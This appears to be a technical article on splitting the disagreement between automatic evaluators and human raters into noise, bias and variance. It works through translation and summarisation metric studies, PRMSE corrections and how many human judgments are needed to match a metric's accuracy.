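People disagree more on some real items than on others. Suppose 95% of people choose the majority answer on half of the items and 55% choose it on the other half. The average noise is still 25%, but the table shows that the distortions change.

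| Human ratings per item | Items | Leave-one-out error (true noise 25%) | Apparent bias of a perfect, constant judge | Apparent bias of a second human panel of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | all 75–25 | 32.8% | 15.6% | 26.4% |
| 20 | all 75–25 | 25.4% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| 4 | half 95–5, half 55–45 | 27.5% | 21.6% | 25.2% |
| 20 | half 95–5, half 55–45 | 26.6% | 16.4% | 22.1% |

With four ratings per item, varying difficulty brings the leave-one-out error closer to the true noise, but with 20 it moves the error slightly further away. The perfect judge looks worse in both cases. Nearly all of its apparent bias comes from the 55–45 items, where a panel of four picks the wrong answer 43% of the time and a panel of 20 does so 33% of the time.

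### Correcting the noise estimate

Kohavi and Wolpert found that naive estimates, which put observed frequencies straight into the definitions, are biased, and they showed how to correct them. Their definition of bias squares the gap between two proportions, so sampling error in either one inflates the estimate. The earlier A-leaning judge picked A on 80% of its runs when 70% of people did, so its bias was 0.01. With four ratings from the judge and four from people, sampling error adds 0.21/4 + 0.16/4 = 0.0925 on average, so the naive estimate would average 0.1025, about ten times the true value.

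For squared definitions, the correction is exact. If a proportion s comes from n ratings, s(1 − s)/(n − 1) is an unbiased estimate of how much its sampling error adds, so we can subtract this for each side. The naive noise estimate, s(1 − s), is too low on average, at (n − 1)/n of the true value. With four ratings, multiplying it by 4/3 corrects this.

There is no exact correction for the noise in Domingos's decomposition. If a share p of people choose A, the noise on that item is the smaller of p and 1 − p. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, proved that using an uncertain estimate of p in this formula generally gives a biased result. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, proved that the minority share within a panel never overstates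 the noise on average. On an item where most people prefer A, a panel that splits 2–2 has a minority share of one half, the highest possible, while a unanimous panel has a minority share of zero.

With four people, we can therefore put bounds on the noise. When a panel splits 3–1, the minority share and the leave-one-out error are both 25%. When it splits 2–2, the minority share is 50% but the leave-one-out error is 100%, because whichever person we set aside faces a 2–1 majority for the other answer. The leave-one-out error never understates the noise on average, so the true noise lies between the averages of the two measures. In the example where every item is 75–25, the minority share averages 22.3% and the leave-one-out error averages 32.8%.

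If all items were equally contested, we could do better. Let d be the rate at which two people disagree about the same item, which we can estimate without bias from any two ratings. Then the noise is

(1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2

In the 75–25 example, d is 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375, and the formula gives a noise of 0.25. If the split varies between items, 0.25 is the lowest noise compatible with d, and the highest is d itself, 0.375. Noise would equal d if people were unanimous on some items and evenly split on the rest. AlpacaEval's leave-one-out figure for people, 34.3%, is also consistent with any noise from about 26% to 34%.

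To narrow the range, we need to know how much difficulty varies. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, studied the same problem with coins, each with its own unknown chance of landing heads. If we toss each coin twice and each of the four possible sequences comes up for a quarter of the coins, nearly all the coins must be fair. If some coins favored heads and others favored tails, we would see more double heads and double tails. We can therefore learn a good deal about the whole set from two tosses per coin, even though we learn little about any single coin.

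For evaluators, the coin is an item and each toss is a human verdict. Let pᵢ be the share of people who would choose A on item i. With t ratings per item, Tian and colleagues estimate the average of pᵢ, of pᵢ² and so on up to the t-th power. The estimate for the k-th power is the average over items of

C(Xᵢ, k) / C(t, k)

where Xᵢ is the number of people who chose A and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The formula gives the share of groups of k ratings in which everyone chose A. If three of four people chose A, then C(3, 2)/C(4, 2) = 3/6, since three of the six possible pairs of raters both chose A. A computer then searches for a spread of difficulty whose averages match these estimates, and the noise follows from that spread. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, recommend choosing the spread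 that makes the observed counts most probable, and proved that this is about as accurate as any method can be when items far outnumber the ratings of each one.

Some uncertainty would remain even with unlimited items, because t ratings per item give information only about the first t averages. In the mixed example, where the true noise is 25%, two ratings per item would place the noise between 18.0% and 29.5%. With four ratings, we can also see how often panels split 2–2, which narrows the range to 21.5–27.1%.

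### Correcting the bias estimate

If every item is equally contested and the judge never changes its answer, we can find the judge's true bias by solving the compression formula D − 0.5 = (1 − 2N)(e − 0.5) for e, with the panel's error rate in place of the noise N. Suppose a judge has an apparent bias of 30% when compared with panels of four in the 75–25 example. The panels are wrong 15.6% of the time, so the true bias is 0.5 − (0.5 − 0.30)/(1 − 2 × 0.156) = 0.209, or about 21%. If the judge's answers vary between runs, the majority of its four runs can also be wrong, so the correction needs a second factor of the same kind.

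The equal-difficulty correction fails if items vary in difficulty, because the effect of a mistake on the apparent bias depends on which item the judge gets wrong. Take a constant judge that is wrong on 20% of the mixed items. If all its mistakes fall on 55–45 items, its apparent bias is 24.6%, only 3 points above a perfect judge's. If they all fall on 95–5 items, it is 41.3%. The correction would give 13% and 37%, when both should be 20%.

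A better correction has to model the judge and the people together. Tian and colleagues extended their method to items with two hidden probabilities, which here would be the share of people who choose A and the share of the judge's runs that choose A. The bias is then the share of items for which one probability is above one half and the other is below it. When many items have probabilities near one half, a small error in the fitted values can change this share substantially, so it would be prudent to report a range for the bias.

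### Correcting squared error for numeric scores

The problem is much easier for numeric scores, because averages of squared errors can be corrected exactly. Researchers in educational testing developed proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) to check automatic essay scores. It estimates how much of the variation in true scores the automatic scores account for. *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* (Loukina, Madnani and colleagues, 2020) applied it to noisy human labels.

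Suppose two people score each item. Let H₁ and H₂ be their scores, H̄ the average of the two and M the automatic score. RSMTool's *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation of a scoring toolkit that includes the measure, sets out the calculation:

rater variance V = average of (H₁ − H₂)² / 2

corrected error = average of (H̄ − M)² − V/2

true-score variance = variance of H̄ − V/2

PRMSE = 1 − corrected error / true-score variance

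The first line halves the squared difference because both ratings contribute error to it. The next two lines subtract V/2 because averaging two independent ratings halves the error variance. Here is an example with five summaries:

| Summary | First person | Second person | Human average | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
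| 5 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 7 |

The squared differences between the two people are 4, 0, 4, 0 and 4, which average 2.4, so V is 1.2. The judge's squared distances from the human average are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 4, which average 1.4. Subtracting V/2, or 0.6, leaves a corrected error of 0.8. The human averages have a variance of 5.2, and subtracting 0.6 leaves 4.6. PRMSE is therefore 1 − 0.8/4.6 = 0.83. Without the corrections, it would be 1 − 1.4/5.2 = 0.73.

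In the decomposition, V is the noise, and the corrected error is the squared bias plus the variance. Running the judge repeatedly on the same summaries would separate bias from variance. If its scores for the same summary had a variance of 0.3 from run to run, the average squared bias would be the corrected error of 0.8 minus 0.3, or 0.5.

Loukina and colleagues tested PRMSE on 10,000 simulated responses whose true scores they knew. They compared one automatic system, which accounted for 80% of the variation in true scores, with pairs of simulated raters, some of which agreed closely and some of which did not. The uncorrected figure ranged from 0.43 to 0.71 depending on the raters, while PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82. When they compared different systems with different raters, PRMSE ranked the systems correctly, while a common adjustment, subtracting human–machine agreement from human–human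 agreement, ranked some almost perfect systems below mediocre ones.

The correction depends on how researchers assign the raters. If one person gave all the first scores and another gave all the second scores, a difference in harshness between them would count as random error. Loukina and colleagues therefore advise having several people score different responses, and checking that the two sets of scores have similar means and variances. The theory also assumes that rater error does not depend on the item, and they did not resolve what happens when some items are harder to score than others. Judging from the algebra, this seems to matter less than it does for verdicts, because the correction uses only the average rater variance, which a random sample of items estimates correctly even if the variance differs from item to item. A prejudice shared by all the raters becomes part of the true score,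 so the correction does not remove it.

*Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) applied both PRMSE and a conventional measure of agreement to language-model graders of school work. Casabianca et al., who looked for a rule of thumb in an English proficiency test, say there is still no widely accepted value above which a scoring system is good enough to use.

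### How many repeats does it take?

For numeric scores, two ratings per item are enough if there are enough items. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 responses with two human scores each, or about 500 if the two sets of scores correlate above 0.65. In their simulations with poorly agreeing raters, the highest and lowest estimates of PRMSE for the same system differed by 1.01 with 100 double-scored responses and by 0.24 with 1,000. Some estimates from 100 responses were around 1.6, although a system that accounts for all of the variation has a PRMSE of only 1. The share of the data set that was double-scored did not matter, so researchers can score a random subset twice and everything else once, provided the subset is large enough.

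For verdicts, the number of people needed depends on how contested the items are. When people split 75–25 on an item, a panel of 19 picks the wrong majority less than 1% of the time. When they split 55–45, it takes about 270 people to bring that below 5%. Ushio and colleagues found that the minority share also approaches the true noise faster on clear items, where its error shrinks in proportion to 1/m (m is the number of ratings), than on nearly tied ones, where it shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. They calculated that about 50 labels per image were enough to estimate the noise in a set of 10,000 photographs to within 0.3 percentage points. This calculation relied on the fact that a program could sort those photographs into two classes with an error of only 0.05%. Comparisons of chatbot answers, on which people disagree far more often, would need many more labels per item.

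Judge runs cost less than human ratings, so there is less reason to stop at four. Guidance from machine learning, where a repeat means retraining a program on a new sample, suggests many more repeats. Weka's *BVDecompose*, a standard implementation of Kohavi and Wolpert's method, uses 50 by default. *Practical bias variance decomposition* (Bouckaert, 2008) recommends 100 samples within each of ten divisions of the data and a test set of at least 2,000 items, with fewer only for programs whose predictions are stable.

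A limited budget forces a choice between more items and more ratings of each. For ranking translation systems, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating a set of documents once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated comparisons of two models against human judgments and found that more ratings per item helped more when the measure was mean absolute error, while more items helped more when it was a count of wins. With 1,000 items, detecting a significant difference in mean absolute error took at least 25 raters per item. Rating everything once is sound for ranking systems, but it gives no way to separate noise from bias on individual items. Rating a random subset twice requires few extra ratings and at least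 puts bounds on how large the noise is.

### What one label per item cannot show

Suppose a judge never changes its answer and matches a single human label on 75% of items. It may be wrong about a quarter of the items, with people unanimous on all of them. Or it may be right about every item, with each person picking the majority answer 75% of the time. Adding more items would not distinguish these cases, and under Domingos's assumption of noise-free labels, the whole 25% would count as bias.

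With one label per item, we can still set an upper limit on the noise. No evaluator whose verdicts are independent of the labels can disagree with people less often than the true label does, so if the judge's expected disagreement is 25%, the noise cannot exceed 25%. We can also estimate the judge's variance, which requires no human labels. If two judges rate the same items, we can compare their disagreement rates to see which matches individual people more often, though not necessarily which has the lower bias.

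One label per item is enough to estimate noise if we already know the majority answer from another source. Ishida and colleagues proved that the share of labels that disagree with the majority answer is then an unbiased estimate, because we no longer have to infer which answer is the minority from an uncertain proportion. If large panels had already settled the majority answer on 1,000 items, and 250 of 1,000 fresh labels disagreed with it, the estimated noise would be 25%, with a standard error of at most 1.4 percentage points. The fresh labels would have to come from the same kind of people as the panels, answering the same question. If experts had settled the answers and crowd workers supplied the labels, the 25% would include any systematic difference between the two groups.

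## What did the decomposition show for translation and summarisation metrics?

Nearly all the disagreement between metrics and people was due to bias. Wei and Jia applied Domingos's decomposition to text metrics in 2021 and found that human noise and the metrics' variance together added no more than about 2 percentage points to any metric's error. The metrics they tested are now old, and the competitions that supplied their translation data have since changed how they rank metrics.

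### The two data sets

The translation data came from the WMT competitions of 2016 to 2019 and covered translation into English. Comparing the 261 systems only within the same year and language pair gave 1,324 pairs of systems. Crowd workers and researchers saw each translation next to an English reference and rated from 0 to 100 how adequately it expressed the reference's meaning. They rated between 1,306 and 5,117 outputs per system, most of them only once.

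Wei and Jia scored the same outputs with BLEU, BERTScore, TER, chrF and BLEURT. TER counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference, chrF counts shared runs of characters, and BLEURT is a neural network trained to predict human ratings. BLEURT was trained on WMT ratings up to 2018, so Wei and Jia tested it only on the 2019 systems.

The summaries came from SummEval, which has 100 summaries from each of 17 systems, giving 136 pairs of systems to compare. Three experts rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and Wei and Jia averaged the four ratings. They tested BERTScore again, along with four other metrics. ROUGE-4 counts shared runs of four words, and ROUGE-WE is a version of ROUGE that gives credit for words with similar meanings. METEOR matches word stems and synonyms as well as exact words, and SUPERT needs no reference summary.

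Their 10,000 bootstrap trials brought the simulation error below 0.1 percentage points, but more trials cannot make up for a small number of systems. Each of the 17 summarisers appears in 16 pairs, so badly misranking just one of them can raise a metric's error by as much as 12 percentage points.

### What the errors consisted of

The table gives the results in percentage points. The noise and variance columns already include Domingos's multipliers, so each row adds up to the observed error, apart from rounding. A "second human evaluation" is a fresh sample of human ratings as large as the original, and its bias is zero by assumption.

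| Task | Evaluator | Observed error | Noise term | Bias | Variance term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | True label | 4.7 | 4.7 | 0 | 0 |
| | Second human evaluation | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0 | 4.7 |
| | BERTScore | 10.2 | 0.3 | 8.6 | 1.3 |
| | chrF | 12.4 | 1.0 | 10.5 | 0.9 |
| | BLEURT (2019 only) | 12.8 | 0.5 | 10.8 | 1.6 |
| | BLEU | 14.1 | 0.8 | 12.7 | 0.7 |
| | TER | 18.4 | 0.2 | 17.3 | 0.9 |
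| Summarisation | True label | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| | Second human evaluation | 6.7 | 2.2 | 0 | 4.6 |
| | ROUGE-4 | 29.6 | −0.6 | 29.4 | 0.8 |
| | METEOR | 29.6 | 0.4 | 28.7 | 0.5 |
| | ROUGE-WE | 31.7 | 0.7 | 30.1 | 0.8 |
| | BERTScore | 33.0 | −0.4 | 33.8 | −0.4 |
| | SUPERT | 39.0 | 0.0 | 38.2 | 0.8 |

(Wei and Jia print the figures for the true label in the variance column, but their text defines them as noise, and a fixed answer has no variance.)

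BERTScore's bias of 8.6% means that its typical verdict was wrong on 114 of the 1,324 translation pairs, compared with 168 for BLEU. In summarisation, ROUGE-4's typical verdict was wrong on 40 of 136 pairs and METEOR's on 39. An appendix gives ROUGE's error against the true labels as 22.1% instead of 29.4% without explaining the difference, but even the lower figure is far above the experts' error. BERTScore had the lowest bias of the five metrics in translation but the second highest in summarisation, so a metric's bias in one task doesn't reliably predict its bias in another.

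Larger test sets would barely have reduced the error. Without the noise term, BERTScore's error in translation is 8.6 + 1.3 = 9.9%, and unlimited test sentences would reduce it only to 8.6%. They would reduce BLEU's error from 13.4% to 12.7%. Replacing BLEU with BERTScore on the same sentences reduces the error by 3.5 points, five times as much as unlimited data would reduce BLEU's.

In summarisation, BERTScore would have been slightly less accurate with unlimited summaries. Its variance term is negative because variation in its predictions corrected more errors, in total, on the 46 pairs where its typical prediction was wrong than it introduced on the 90 where it was right. With unlimited summaries, it would rank the wrong system higher in all 46 pairs, and its error against the true labels would rise from 33.4% to 33.8%.

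The negative noise terms, for ROUGE-4 and BERTScore, mean that mistaken human verdicts hid slightly more of the metric's errors than they added.

### Why human noise added so little

In translation, human verdicts from a sample of this size differ from the true label 4.7% of the time, so even a metric that always gave the true label would have an observed error of 4.7%. No fixed set of verdicts could do better in Wei and Jia's simulation. Yet noise added only 0.3 points to BERTScore's error and 0.8 to BLEU's, which Wei and Jia found counterintuitive.

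They explain it through the multiplier on the noise, which is close to zero on pairs where the metric's choice is close to chance. They infer that the metric's choice tends to be close to chance on the pairs where people are unsure. When the metric's choice is certain, people are usually certain too, so there is little noise to multiply.

Uncertainty cannot be the whole explanation, because BERTScore found a statistically significant difference on more than half of the pairs where the human ratings did not. On such pairs its verdict rarely changes, so the multiplier is close to +1 or −1. The noise term can still be small if the positive and negative contributions cancel. If BERTScore's verdicts never changed, a total noise of 4.7 points and a noise term of 0.3 would mean that 2.5 points fell on pairs it got right and 2.2 on pairs it got wrong. On the contested pairs, then, BERTScore matched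 the true label only about half the time.

The second human evaluation shows how concentrated the noise was. If every pair had 4.7% noise, its noise term would be 4.3 points, but the actual figure is 1.9. That is what we would see if people chose the wrong system 30% of the time on about 16% of the pairs and never on the rest. (This is a new calculation from the table, and the real noise levels must vary more smoothly.)

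Some of the labels treated as true must also be wrong, since the bootstrap cannot correct mistakes in the original averages. If the chance of a wrong label on each pair equals the noise estimated for that pair, about 62 of the 1,324 labels name the worse system as the better one. Wrong labels make some of BERTScore's correct choices look like mistakes and hide some of its real mistakes. These effects should roughly cancel, because the noise was split almost equally between the pairs BERTScore got right and the pairs it got wrong. A metric that always picked the better system would have no mistakes to hide, so the wrong labels would give it an apparent bias of nearly 5%.

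We should therefore not expect any metric to agree with people on 100% of pairs. With this many ratings per system, a realistic ceiling is about 95%. Wei and Jia recommend publishing such a ceiling alongside the metrics' scores, so that readers can see how much the metrics could still improve.

They also conclude that observed pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs on which the metric and the human averages score the same system higher, is close to the value it would have with perfect labels and unlimited test data. BERTScore's was 89.8%, against 91.4% in the ideal case, and the five translation metrics rank in the same order either way. This depends on the metrics being mediocre on contested pairs. A better metric would give the true label on more of them, so more of its multipliers would be near +1 and noise would make up more of its remaining error.

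### Accuracy or correlation?

Researchers had traditionally judged metrics by Pearson's correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely the systems' average metric scores and average human scores follow a straight line. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn objected in *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) that this number is hard to interpret and does not match how people use metrics, which is to decide which of two systems is better, and Wei and Jia follow them on this point. The 2020 paper also showed that a few very good or very bad systems can inflate the correlation.

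Suppose people give four translation systems average ratings of 70, 71, 72 and 73, and a metric scores the same systems 33, 32, 31 and 30. The metric ranks them in reverse order, and the correlation is −1. Adding a very poor system that people rate 40 and the metric scores 10 raises the correlation to 0.98, although the metric still gets six of the ten pairs of systems wrong.

The poor system also raises the metric's pairwise accuracy, from 0 to 40%, by adding four easy pairs. But 40% is still clearly a bad result, while a correlation of 0.98 looks excellent. Another advantage of accuracy is that we can divide the errors behind it into bias, variance and noise. A correlation of 0.9 might come from a perfect metric and noisy ratings, or from a biased metric and precise ratings. Wei and Jia accept Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, as an alternative because without ties it equals twice the accuracy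 minus one.

### How WMT ranks metrics now

WMT ranked metrics by pairwise accuracy from 2021 to 2023 and then replaced it with soft pairwise accuracy, according to Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. The new measure takes account of how strong the evidence is on each side. For each pair of systems, X and Y, a statistical test produces one p-value from the human scores and another from the metric's scores. A value near 0 is strong evidence that X is better, a value near 1 is strong evidence for Y, and 0.5 favours neither. The metric's credit for the pair is

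1 − |human p-value − metric p-value|

and its final score is the average over all pairs.

If the human p-value is 0.40 and the metric's is 0.60, the human and metric scores rank the two systems in opposite orders, but there isn't much evidence for either ranking. Pairwise accuracy gives the metric 0 for this pair, while soft pairwise accuracy gives it 0.80. Chance differences between nearly equal systems therefore don't lower a metric's soft pairwise accuracy much.

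Soft pairwise accuracy can also penalise a metric for being more precise than people. Another metric with a p-value of 0.01 on the same pair would agree with people about the winner but receive only 0.61. If X is better and the human evaluation was too small to establish it, the more accurate metric gets the lower score. Soft pairwise accuracy therefore measures agreement with a particular human evaluation, including its uncertainty, rather than how often a metric finds the better system. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, call it a heuristic, because p-values are neither effect sizes nor calibrated probabilities.

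The change made little difference to the scores. Lavie and colleagues calculated both measures for the 2025 competition, and the two differed by at most 0.033 for any evaluator. But the soft version separated the evaluators into 20 statistically distinct ranks instead of 10.

The 2025 competition covered 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems for each. For most pairs, raters marked the errors in a translation before giving it a score from 0 to 100. Across the 14 language pairs with reference translations, the language-model judge GPT-4.1 had a pairwise accuracy of 84.9%, compared with 78.3% for chrF, 77.2% for BERTScore and 76.7% for BLEU. These figures are not comparable with those from 2016 to 2019, because the 2025 texts were chosen to be difficult and most of the translations were out of English. The older reference-based metrics beat GPT-4.1 at comparing individual translations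 of the same passage, which the organisers could not fully explain.

WMT (2026) showed raters three translations at a time and announced that it would rank evaluators by their correlation with the resulting scores. This may not mean a return to Pearson's coefficient, because the 2025 report also lists soft pairwise accuracy under correlation. The planned baselines included BLEU, BERTScore and much newer language models. Compact open models are competitive evaluators of translation quality, according to the title of the findings paper cited in *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on translation models.

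### Bias in newer metrics

Lavie and colleagues did not decompose the errors, but the 2025 results contain direct evidence of bias. Some developers train their translation systems to score well on a particular metric. That metric can then overrate those systems, and a larger test set would not correct this. COMET-22, a neural metric, is a likely target for such training. When the organisers removed the systems that might have been trained this way, COMET-22's soft pairwise accuracy rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BERTScore's hardly changed, going from 0.770 to 0.764.

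Poor reference translations seem to be another source of bias. BLEU, BERTScore and three similar metrics scored 0.14 to 0.16 lower in language pairs where people rated the reference below some competing translations than in those where the reference ranked first. Several language-model judges that did not see the reference scored higher in the pairs with poorer references, so those pairs were probably not just harder to judge.

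The organisers also calculated how large a difference in scores has to be to be meaningful. A BLEU difference of 0.87 points gives 80% confidence that the difference is statistically significant, meaning that it would probably hold for a new sample of text. A difference of 3.0 points gives 80% confidence that human raters would also find a significant difference in the same direction. For GPT-4.1, the corresponding figures are 1.5 and 6.1. Bias accounts for some of the gap between the two thresholds, but so does human noise, since human ratings may not show a significant difference even when the metric is right.

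Gao and colleagues ran nearly the same analysis as Wei and Jia on newer metrics. They took six data sets from the WMT competitions of 2022 to 2024 and treated the average human score difference over each full data set as the truth. They then drew 1,000 smaller samples and calculated a 95% confidence interval from each. If a metric is unbiased, about 95% of its intervals should contain the true difference. GEMBA, which prompts a language model for a score, produced very narrow intervals, and only about 30% of them contained the true difference.

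That is strong evidence of bias under squared loss, but a metric that exaggerated every difference between systems would fail the same test and still rank every pair correctly. Another of their analyses is more relevant to choosing between systems. On Czech-to-Ukrainian translation, they compared a test based on 80 human-rated segments with one based on 880 segments scored by MetricX, a strong neural metric. For some pairs of systems, the human test was more likely to detect which system was better. An unbiased metric with eleven times as much data should have had the advantage on every pair.

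Neither study divides a current evaluator's pairwise error into bias, variance and noise. In 2025, GPT-4.1 disagreed with the human ranking on 15.1% of pairs. If it did better on closely matched systems than BERTScore had earlier, noise should account for a larger part of that figure. The noise could be estimated from 14 of the language pairs, in which two people rated each translation independently. The second set of ratings arrived too late for the organisers to analyse fully, so their main results are based on the first.

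## When is an automatic score more accurate than a limited number of human judgments?

An automatic score compares two systems more accurately than human ratings do when the metric's bias causes less error than chance variation in the human averages. The chance error shrinks as people rate more outputs, so each metric has a break-even point, the number of human judgments at which both methods are equally accurate. For translation, Wei and Jia estimate that BERTScore's break-even point is about 600 crowd judgments per system.

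### A model of the break-even point

Suppose one translation system is truly d points better than another, and people give each system n ratings with a standard deviation of σ. The difference between the two human averages then has a standard error of σ√(2/n), and the ratings favour the worse system with probability

Φ(−d / (σ√(2/n)))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. In the 2019 WMT evaluation σ was 28.8 points. If the true gap is 1 point, 600 ratings per system give a standard error of 1.66 points and pick the worse system 27% of the time. With 5,000 ratings the standard error is 0.58 and the figure drops to 4%.

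The metric's side of the model is new, not Wei and Jia's. Convert the metric's scores to the human scale and let it score unlimited sentences, so that it has no variance. The gap it measures is d plus an offset caused by its bias. For any one pair of systems the offset is fixed, so the metric is either always right or always wrong. Across many pairs, suppose the offsets follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of τ. Among pairs with a true gap of d, the metric then picks the worse system in a share Φ(−d/τ) of cases. This is the human formula with τ in place of the standard error, so people and the metric are equally accurate when τ = σ√(2/n), which gives a break-even point of

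n* = 2σ² / τ²

If σ is 28.8, a break-even point of 600 judgments corresponds to offsets of about 1.7 points. Halving the offsets would raise the break-even point to 2,400 judgments.

If a metric has no offset, enough automatic ratings can detect smaller differences between systems than a limited number of human ratings can. *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems* (von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues, 2022) calculates the smallest difference that an evaluation can reliably detect when each output is either adequate or inadequate. It corrects for the metric's error rates, so more metric ratings always help. With 1,000 human ratings, the smallest detectable difference is 4.3 percentage points. A metric that is right only 70% of the time needs about 10,000 ratings to do better, at 3.5 points, and reaches 1.5 points with 50,000.

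This works only if the error rates are correct for both systems. Suppose two systems each produce adequate outputs half the time, and a metric correctly identifies 70% of the adequate outputs from the first, 75% of those from the second, and 70% of the inadequate outputs from both. If we assume 70% throughout, the second system will appear 6 percentage points better, however many outputs we score. When von Däniken and colleagues applied their method to WMT data, most trained metrics performed differently on different systems (the variation τ represents), so they had to estimate the error rates separately for each system.

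### Break-even points in translation and summarisation

Wei and Jia used simulation to find how many human judgments it takes to match a metric's accuracy. They sampled human evaluations of different sizes from the WMT data, measured how often evaluations of each size picked the wrong system, and compared the result with each metric's bias. BERTScore's bias was 8.6%, and human evaluations reached the same error at about 600 judgments per system.

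The model can be checked against another of their figures, the 4.7% human error in the full WMT evaluations. If the true gaps between systems also follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of s, the metric's average error over all pairs is arctan(τ/s)/π. Fitting this formula to BERTScore gives an s of about 6 points. The model then predicts that human error falls to 4.7% at about 2,100 judgments per system. Those evaluations used between 1,312 and 5,612, so the prediction is plausible.

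The same calculation gives rough break-even points for the other metrics.

| Metric | Bias | Typical offset (τ) | Break-even point, judgments per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 8.6% | 1.7 points | 600 (Wei and Jia's figure) |
| chrF | 10.5% | 2.1 points | about 390 |
| BLEU | 12.7% | 2.5 points | about 260 |
| TER | 17.3% | 3.6 points | about 130 |

These figures favour the metrics in two ways. First, they assume unlimited test sentences. On test sets the size of WMT's, BERTScore's error against the true labels was 9.9%, which lowers its break-even point to about 450.

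The second is that they assume people rate separate samples of each system's output. If people rate both systems on the same sentences, a difficult sentence lowers both averages, so its effect on the difference between them partly cancels. If the two systems' ratings on a sentence have a correlation of ρ, the break-even point is multiplied by 1 − ρ, so a correlation of 0.3 would reduce a break-even point of 600 to 420. Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, used this design for Microsoft's own evaluations of translation systems. Each annotator also rated the same number of sentences from each system, so a harsh annotator affected all the systems equally.

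In summarisation, no metric came close to the experts at any number of judgments. The least biased metrics ranked about 29% of the pairs wrongly, and by the model's estimate, fewer than ten expert ratings per system would match that error rate.

### The noiseless annotator

Human ratings of a system scatter partly because people are inconsistent and partly because some of its outputs are better than others. The law of total variance separates the two causes:

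variance of all ratings = variance of the outputs' true scores + average variance among ratings of the same output

For 2019, the standard deviation was 28.8 points for all ratings and 21.4 points for repeated ratings of the same translation. Subtracting the variances (830 − 459) leaves 371 for real differences in quality, which is a standard deviation of 19.3 points.

Wei and Jia use this to describe a "perfect annotator", who always gives an output the average rating it would receive from unlimited people. "Noiseless" is a better word, because any prejudice the crowd shares would remain in that average. Such an annotator removes the second term but not the first. The ratio of 830 to 371, called the efficiency ratio, is about 2.2, so one noiseless judgment is worth about 2.2 ordinary ones. The ratio ranged from 1.5 to 2.5 in the four years of WMT data, which is why BERTScore's break-even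 point drops from 600 ordinary judgments to about 300 noiseless ones.

For the summaries, the ratio was 1.7 for crowdworkers and 1.2 for experts. The experts already agreed so closely that removing all their remaining inconsistency would reduce the number of ratings needed by only a sixth. Better training and clearer instructions can therefore lower that number only to a limit, after which researchers have to rate more outputs or compare the systems on the same inputs.

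A noiseless annotator can still choose the wrong system because they rate only a sample of each system's outputs. Similarly, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that a model's measured accuracy would differ on another sample of test items, even if we knew the correct label for every item. In von Däniken and colleagues' calculations, the smallest difference that 1,000 ratings from an error-free metric can reliably detect is about 4 percentage points.

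### How many judgments does it take to detect one point?

Wei and Jia also ran a power analysis, which calculates how many judgments a study needs to have a good chance of finding a real difference. They set the false positive rate at 5% and the chance of detecting the difference at 95%. The standard formula for the number of judgments per system is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 1.645)² × σ² / d² ≈ 26σ² / d²

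The 1.96 comes from the false positive rate and the 1.645 from the chance of detection. If a noiseless annotator's scores have a standard deviation of 19.3 points and the gap is 1 point, n is about 9,700, close to the 10,000 that Wei and Jia report. The top five Chinese-to-English systems in 2019 were within 3 points of one another.

They describe the result as a pairwise judgment that is about 90% accurate, but the analysis sets a stricter requirement, that the difference be statistically significant. With 10,000 noiseless judgments and a gap of 1 point, the worse system would have the higher average less than once in 1,000 evaluations. A developer who only has to choose one of the two systems, and wants to be right nine times out of ten, needs 2 × 1.28² × σ²/d² judgments, about an eighth as many. The table gives both requirements, calculated from the 2019 standard deviations.

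| True gap | To detect it: noiseless | To detect it: ordinary crowd | To choose correctly 90% of the time: noiseless | To choose correctly 90% of the time: ordinary crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 9,700 | 21,600 | 1,200 | 2,700 |
| 2 points | 2,400 | 5,400 | 300 | 680 |
| 3 points | 1,100 | 2,400 | 140 | 300 |
| 5 points | 390 | 860 | 50 | 110 |

So 10,000 is the number of judgments needed to prove a small improvement, not the number to compare a metric against when choosing a system.

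Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calculated that detecting a preference between two outputs takes about 2.63/δ² votes, where δ is the distance from an even split. This assumes a 5% false positive rate and a 90% chance of detection. If 55% of people prefer one model, δ is 0.05 and the study needs about 1,050 votes. With about 160 votes, a simple majority would pick the preferred model nine times out of ten.

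Lee applied the formula to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two chatbots. Of 34 pairs of models with at least 200 votes, excluding ties, six had splits closer than 60 to 40. The median number of votes needed for those six was about 500. This is a best case because it assumes the votes are independent. At a split of 55 to 45, a correlation of 0.001 between all the votes would raise the number needed above 10,000, although Lee found almost no correlation among votes on the same prompt.

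Ranking systems also takes fewer human judgments than measuring the differences between them precisely. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of speech synthesis in Indian languages, the order of five or seven systems became stable with 100 to 200 raters and about 1,000 sentences, but the differences between systems next to each other in the ranking remained uncertain.

### Do metrics win when two systems are close?

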